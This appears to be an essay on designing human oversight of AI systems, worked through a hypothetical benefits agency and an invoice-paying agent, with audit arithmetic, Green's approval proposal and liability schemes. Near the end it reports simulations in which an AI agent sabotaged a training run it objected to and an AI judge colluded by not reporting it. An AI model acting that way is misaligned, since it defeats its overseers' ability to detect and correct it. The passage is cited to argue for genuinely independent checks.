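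Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is a weaker safeguard than reviewing them beforehand. If an agent makes 400 payments a week, checking a random 20 of them would soon reveal a common error, but would have only a 5% chance of including any particular fraudulent payment, and the money may be gone by the time of the check.

Speed weakens the governance requirement least, because that requirement never depended on a person approving each action. In fact, the agency now has to write down what the agent may do, which it could avoid while a clerk approved everything. The danger is that permissions grow. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active users had written their own standing permissions, many of them broad enough to allow almost anything. Someone at the agency should be responsible for the list of permissions and make sure they expire. The payment software,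 not the agent, should produce the log, so that an auditor can compare what the agent did with what it reported.

### Keeping approval for what nobody can undo

Alerts and later review help only if the harm can still be stopped or undone, which is the main argument for having a person approve irreversible actions in advance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) says developers should explicitly specify the oversight for actions such as money transfers, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. It recommends a preview, confirmation or approval for high-impact ones. Anthropic still advises users to review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

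Such actions also seem rare enough for careful review. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. However, its own model classified the actions, and it classified each one in isolation. That method would probably classify the change to the printer firm's bank details as reversible, since anyone can type the old number back in. But the change determines where money will go later. The agency should consider what an action makes possible, as well as whether someone can reverse it.

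Payments make up 4% of the invoice agent's actions, or 80 a day. Approving all of them would soon take the clerk past 50 requests, after which Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in 20. It would be better to let the agent pay regular suppliers at accounts someone has already verified, and to require approval for changed accounts, new suppliers and unusually large sums. If there were 20 of those a week, the clerk could spend 15 minutes on each and need only five hours.

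The automated check should look at these cases first, since it did far better than people in Anthropic's experiment. The clerk should still review them, because the testers had only the text of a command to go on. The clerk can phone the printer firm on the number in last year's contract and ask whether it has changed banks. Human review has tended to add accuracy when the reviewer has information the agent lacks, as the clerk would after that call. The clerk can also explain the decision afterwards. Approving from the same screen that the agent used would provide neither benefit.

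Some actions, such as an agent's trades in a moving market, are irreversible and happen too fast for anyone to approve. Breeden suggests considering market-wide limits or stops on trading in case faulty AI models cause a crash. An individual firm still has to decide how much it can afford to lose before a person could react. If the agent could lose more than that in that time, the firm should lower the agent's limits or not let it trade.

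## Arrangements that meet each requirement by different means

The benefits agency could divide the work of explaining decisions, catching errors and supplying the director's records instead of giving it all to one caseworker. It could have an appeals officer answer to claimants, use software to block common mistakes, and hire auditors to find out how often the system is wrong. Several proposals divide the work in a similar way, and the best known would require the agency to justify using the system before it decides any claims.

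### Justify the system before using it

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

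Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research, including Skitka's experiments and Stevenson and Doleac's study of judges in Virginia, suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them.

The second flaw follows from the first. Oversight that doesn't work still reassures the public, so agencies adopt systems they should have fixed or abandoned, and their staff take the blame for the results. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of an incorrect face recognition match. The software's vendors blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green grants that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible.

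Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to complete two stages before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. In the first, it would write a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Green would prohibit some uses, such as police face recognition, however accurate the algorithm becomes. For other uses, appropriateness would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

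| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit |

The benefits agency could let a well-tested system check whether income exceeds a legal limit, because that check needs little discretion. Deciding whether a family's circumstances justify an exceptional hardship payment needs much more discretion.

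If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, the report must also show that they can. Green suggests testing this in experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, and continuing to track overrides once the system is in use. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject it. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

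After a failure, this would let people ask why the director thought caseworkers would notice the misread payslip, and not only why one caseworker missed it.

But a one-time approval can quickly become outdated. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) warns that a parliament which checks oversight only once a session "is reviewing a historical record". If the agency's vendor replaces the model every few months, the council will have approved a system the agency no longer uses. Green's continued monitoring helps, but the approval should probably also lapse if the measured error rate rises above a stated limit.

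Extra procedure may also be a burden in itself. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) criticises the American habit of responding to each failure of oversight by adding more procedural requirements. Green limits the proposal to high-stakes uses, which seems wise, since a council that also had to approve every minor tool would soon stop reading the reports.

Zhang (2025) argues in *Nirvana AI Governance* that policymakers often justify human oversight on the grounds that AI is not fully reliable, and that this is a fallacy unless they also show that human involvement would produce a better outcome. Green would agree, but the same test applies to a council that rejects an algorithm. If the system is wrong on 2% of claims and the caseworkers who would replace it are wrong on 10%, rejecting it leads to 800 more wrong decisions a week. Green correctly replies that an agency without the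 algorithm can still pursue other reforms, but it would have to keep deciding claims in the meantime.

Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore an AI's advice just when it would help them most. On this view, decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to following the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. This could be good advice for types of claim where tests show that caseworkers mostly add errors. But a doctor who had made that commitment in the heart-sounds experiment would have kept following the AI as it got worse, until it was wrong every time. Anyone who makes such a commitment therefore needs somebody else to watch for the AI's errors.

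### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide that watching into three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** stops or changes individual outputs before they do harm. A caseworker who blocks a wrong refusal is doing this.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many outputs, then changes the AI, the task or the organisation. The analyst who noticed that the system misread two-month payslips was doing this.
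- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. An officer might use claimants' complaints to make the vendor retrain the system.

The layers are roles, so the same caseworker can correct a claim and report the pattern behind it. They differ from the three lines of defence that banks use, which separate the people who take a risk from those who check them.

Overseers at every layer need much the same knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues require of an individual supervisor. This helps to show which layer should handle a problem. A caseworker with access to the payslip can catch a misread date, but only someone who compares thousands of decisions can see that the system wrongly refuses single parents twice as often as couples.

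Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by documenting oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that responsibility would be lost between two formally assigned overseers. These were exercises on paper, and they don't show that an organisation with three layers of oversight catches more errors than one with a single good reviewer.

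### The people around the loop

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use an AI system, and on their relationships with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. An organisation can fill every role and still lack these relationships. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law comes from networks of interaction. On this view, professionals don't simply carry their expertise from one workplace to another.

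Suppose that a caseworker puzzled by a payslip used to ask a colleague, who knew that the local factory paid every four weeks. If an AI system now gives a confident answer, the caseworker may not ask, and a new recruit will never learn about the factory's pay schedule. Chatbots may make this worse by agreeing with their users. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so.

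Relationships between caseworkers and developers matter because caseworkers know which mistakes leave a family without rent money and developers know which ones they can fix. Banks notes that advocates of user-centred design want developers to study how people work as well as interview experts.

The theory could explain why the same software and training work well in one office and badly in another, but Banks doesn't measure errors, so it remains a hypothesis. The theory also conflicts somewhat with the case for independent reviewers, since colleagues who talk can pass on mistakes as well as knowledge. The agency could have caseworkers record their decisions first and discuss the difficult ones afterwards. A weekly one-hour meeting for 20 caseworkers would take 20 hours of staff time, and it would be easy to cut because nobody would notice the effect for months.

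### Documenting each method

Manheim and Homewood put the burden of proof on whoever develops or deploys a system. Saying that a human is in the loop does not show that the supervision is good enough, so the organisation must explain which risks each method addresses and how the method could fail. They offer a template with seven fields, which the benefits agency might complete as follows for a new safeguard in which a caseworker phones people before the most harmful refusals.

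| Field | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Oversight or control method | A caseworker phones any household that a proposed refusal would leave with no income |
| Time-scope and type | During operation, before the letter goes out; human control |
| Purpose and risks mitigated | Wrong refusals that cause hardship before an appeal could correct them |
| Human involvement | One named caseworker has 30 minutes per case and can approve, change or hold the decision |
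| Feasibility conditions | There are at most 200 such refusals a week; the software identifies these households correctly; caseworkers can reach them |
| Failure modes | The caseworker defers to the system; nobody answers the phone; the system invents an income, so the case never reaches a caseworker |
| Review plan | Monthly tests with planted errors, and a fresh assessment after each update or if cases exceed 200 a week |

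The feasibility conditions may be the most valuable field, because they let the agency check its assumptions. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over. That arrangement fails if the operator starts using the car to transport children. Similarly, if a local factory closed and the agency had 400 of these refusals a week, the same staff would have only 15 minutes for each.

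For organisations with no better measure of supervision, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation rates. If caseworkers review every claim and notice 60% of the errors, but another department reinstates half the refusals they block, the agency fixes only 30% of its errors (1 × 0.6 × 0.5). The measure is good at exposing a weak stage like this, but it leaves out wrong overrides, so caseworkers who do more harm than good could still score well.

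They also adapt part of a Microsoft model to grade how mature an organisation's supervision is:

1. The organisation has not defined its risks or does not measure whether its methods address them, and it publishes nothing about them. Manheim and Homewood regard any controls at this level as "safety-washing".
2. It publicises some methods, but they rest on a patchy view of the risks and miss important ones.
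3. It matches risks to methods correctly and in public, but does not monitor every important risk.
4. It also weighs trade-offs and publishes its documentation with the system, but covers only some stages of the system's life or has no continuous monitoring and planned reviews.
5. It covers all the appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed for similar systems, publishes its safeguards before even internal use, and prepares for risks it has not foreseen.

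An agency that can say only that "a caseworker approves every claim" is at the first or second level. But even the fifth level sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. An agency could reach it with mediocre reviewers if it documented their limits honestly. The agency has to test its reviewers to find out how good they are.

### Checklists and trials with known errors

Langer and colleagues compare two ways to test whether human oversight complies with the AI Act. The simpler is a checklist, in which an auditor confirms, for example, that the overseer has learned about automation bias and that there is a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives a detailed example, with questions for each part of Article 14, including whether more than one person oversees each case and whether the overseers' disagreements with the AI are used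 in later updates.

Such questions take little effort to ask and can improve a design before launch, but the answers don't show whether anyone catches errors. Langer and colleagues add that a checklist can always be made longer and more specific, and that without concrete standards an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

The other approach is a trial, in which researchers count how many errors overseers detect over a set period and how accurately they override. Suppose each of the agency's 20 caseworkers handles 100 claims a day, and the agency hides one fictitious claim with a wrong proposal among them. After five working days it has 100 results. If the caseworkers caught 60 of the errors, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. A special test session full of mistakes would probably overstate that rate because of the prevalence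 effect.

The agency must also measure how often reviewers wrongly override correct proposals. If they override 5% of 400 correct proposals, the estimate is accurate to within about two percentage points. This margin leaves more doubt about the result than the ten-point margin on the detection rate, because most proposals are correct. When the system is wrong on 2% of claims, two points of uncertainty about wrong overrides amount to roughly 200 decisions a week, while ten points of uncertainty about detection amount to only 20. A trial of people who supervise an accurate system should therefore include far more correct proposals than wrong ones.

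Trials are expensive, and their results may not apply to another office. Planted errors include only the kinds that somebody thought of. Langer and colleagues also point out that some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

One suggestion is to combine the methods, perhaps by running a trial when a checklist gives unclear results. That seems too lenient for decisions as serious as benefit refusals. An agency that reviews decisions in name only could easily produce a perfect checklist, so a clear result doesn't justify skipping the trial.

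The agency should test its software and procedures as well as its people. DeBardeleben recommends presenting a live set-up with a risky change to see whether the monitor catches it, and checking that staff under stress can reverse a mistaken approval. The agency could feed in 300 fictitious refusals overnight and see whether anyone holds the batch before the letters go out at noon.

European buyers have a particular reason to ask for such evidence now. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that, until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, only contracts can determine whether a human fallback is real. An agency that outsources its reviews could make payment depend on the results of a trial.

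### A redesign of the benefits agency

Suppose the agency's system is wrong on 2% of claims, and a trial shows that routine approval by caseworkers adds more errors than it removes. The agency could then let most decisions take effect without approval and give its caseworkers three other jobs.

**Calls before the worst refusals.** *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a person in the loop for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. For the agency, those cases are households that a refusal would leave with no income. A caseworker could call each household before the agency refuses it. At 30 minutes each, 200 calls a week would take 100 hours. The call could give the caseworker information the system lacked.

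**A random audit.** Each week, auditors recheck 400 claims chosen at random. At ten minutes each, this takes about 67 hours, compared with 1,670 for reviewing everything. On average the sample contains eight wrong decisions. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/400) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points, so a typical week's audit would show only that the error rate is somewhere between 0.6% and 3.4%. After 13 weeks, the agency would have 5,200 results and could estimate a stable rate to within 0.4 points.

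The audit can still give an early warning. If the agency investigates whenever auditors find at least 14 errors in a week, it will have a false alarm about once every 30 weeks. If an update doubles the error rate to 4%, the agency has about a 73% chance of noticing in the first week and a 93% chance of noticing within two.

These figures assume that the auditors are always right. If they were as good as the caseworkers in the earlier arithmetic, they would catch 60% of the errors, wrongly object to 5% of the correct decisions, and report an error rate of 6.1% instead of 2%. A more experienced colleague should therefore re-examine the roughly 24 claims they object to each week, which would take about 12 hours. This removes false alarms but not missed errors, so the auditors should also investigate in depth some claims that appear correct.

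The audit examines only 4% of claims. Of about 200 wrong decisions a week, it would find about eight, and most of the others would take effect without anyone looking at them. The agency needs a good appeals process for the claimants affected by those decisions.

Green is sceptical of relying on appeals, because they put the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Cigna expected only 5% of its patients to appeal. If 150 of the week's errors hurt claimants and the same share of them appealed, the agency would correct seven or eight. The agency could make appealing much easier by stating the facts it relied on ("We took your monthly income to be £2,400"), accepting appeals by phone, and continuing existing payments until it has heard the case.

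If the agency refuses or reduces 2,000 claims a week, a tenth of those claimants appeal, and each appeal takes an hour, appeals would take 200 hours a week. The officer would hear from the claimant, decide the claim afresh, and give their own reasons.

This takes about 380 hours a week, the work of ten full-time caseworkers. Giving every claim four and a half minutes would take twice as many. The agency would save time by not having people look at most claims, but error rates would not measure the loss to claimants who want a human to make every decision. In the EU, the agency would also need a law authorising solely automated decisions with suitable safeguards, and the AI Act would still require it to assign people to oversee the system.

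### Liability without a reviewer

If no caseworker approved a refusal, the agency must answer for it. It could promise to pay the arrears and fixed compensation for every wrong refusal, regardless of fault. Claimants would then not have to prove carelessness, and nobody could use a junior employee as a "moral crumple zone" to absorb the blame. Chiodo and colleagues similarly want the law to recognise how effective different set-ups are and assign responsibility accordingly, to avoid human "scapegoating".

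But liability gives the agency a weak incentive if most errors stay hidden. Suppose compensation is £500 per error. The agency would owe £75,000 a week if all 150 harmful errors came to light, but only £3,750 if 5% did. At £20 an hour, the redesign's 380 hours of human work cost £7,600, so an agency that cared only about money might prefer to cut the work and pay the few people who complained.

The agency could avoid this problem by using the random audit to estimate the number of wrong refusals and paying into a compensation fund according to that estimate. It could then use the fund to find and repay people who never appealed. Because taxpayers would ultimately provide the money, the director should also be personally answerable for the error rate. The agency should also publish what went wrong. Manheim and Homewood see a strong public-policy argument against undisclosed accidents and no-fault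 settlements, since much of the value of examining a failure comes from warning others and preventing a repeat.

Even well-designed liability doesn't stop a particular wrong letter from going out, so the agency still needs fixed limits and independent checks. A second AI model may not be independent enough to serve as a check. DeBardeleben cites Anthropic simulations in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing its work declined to report it because the judge shared the objection. A checking model should at least have different information and a different task, such as comparing incomes with tax records instead of rereading the same payslip.

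### Deciding not to deploy

Manheim and Homewood say that meaningful supervision may be impossible for some systems, and that oversight cannot settle whether anyone should build or use a system. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight is not achievable.

Green argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm so little that it expects staff to override it frequently, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Green also argues that good oversight can make matters worse when the system's purpose is unjust. For example, if reviewers removed every false match from a police face recognition system, its opponents would find it harder to argue that police should not be tracking people at all.

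The benefits agency could let the system approve claims but never propose refusals. Its 20 caseworkers would decide the remaining 2,000 or so claims themselves instead of reviewing the system's proposals, so every refused claimant could question the person who made the decision. If this led to more errors, the agency should tell the public.

The table compares the main arrangements, using the agency's figures where it has them.

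| Arrangement | Requirement served | Weekly cost and main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker approves every claim | Accountability, if they have real discretion; reliability only if they know more than the system | 1,670 hours at ten minutes each; may add errors |
| A caseworker phones before the most harmful refusals | Accountability and reliability | 100 hours; these decisions take longer |
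| Fixed limits in the software | Reliability | Engineers' time; delays some correct decisions |
| Random audit, with authority to stop the system | Governance; reliability in later weeks | About 80 hours; corrects few individual claims |
| Appeals to an officer who decides afresh | Accountability | 200 hours; misses people who don't appeal |
| Liability of the agency | Accountability; some incentive for reliability | Compensation; weak if errors stay hidden |
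| Public approval before use | Governance; accountability of the agency's leaders | Delay before launch; approval may be out of date after an update |
| People decide all refusals | Accountability; reliability only if they are more accurate than the system | 750 hours; nobody checks payments before they go out |
| No AI system | Depends on the people who decide instead | Staff to decide 10,000 claims, who make errors of their own |
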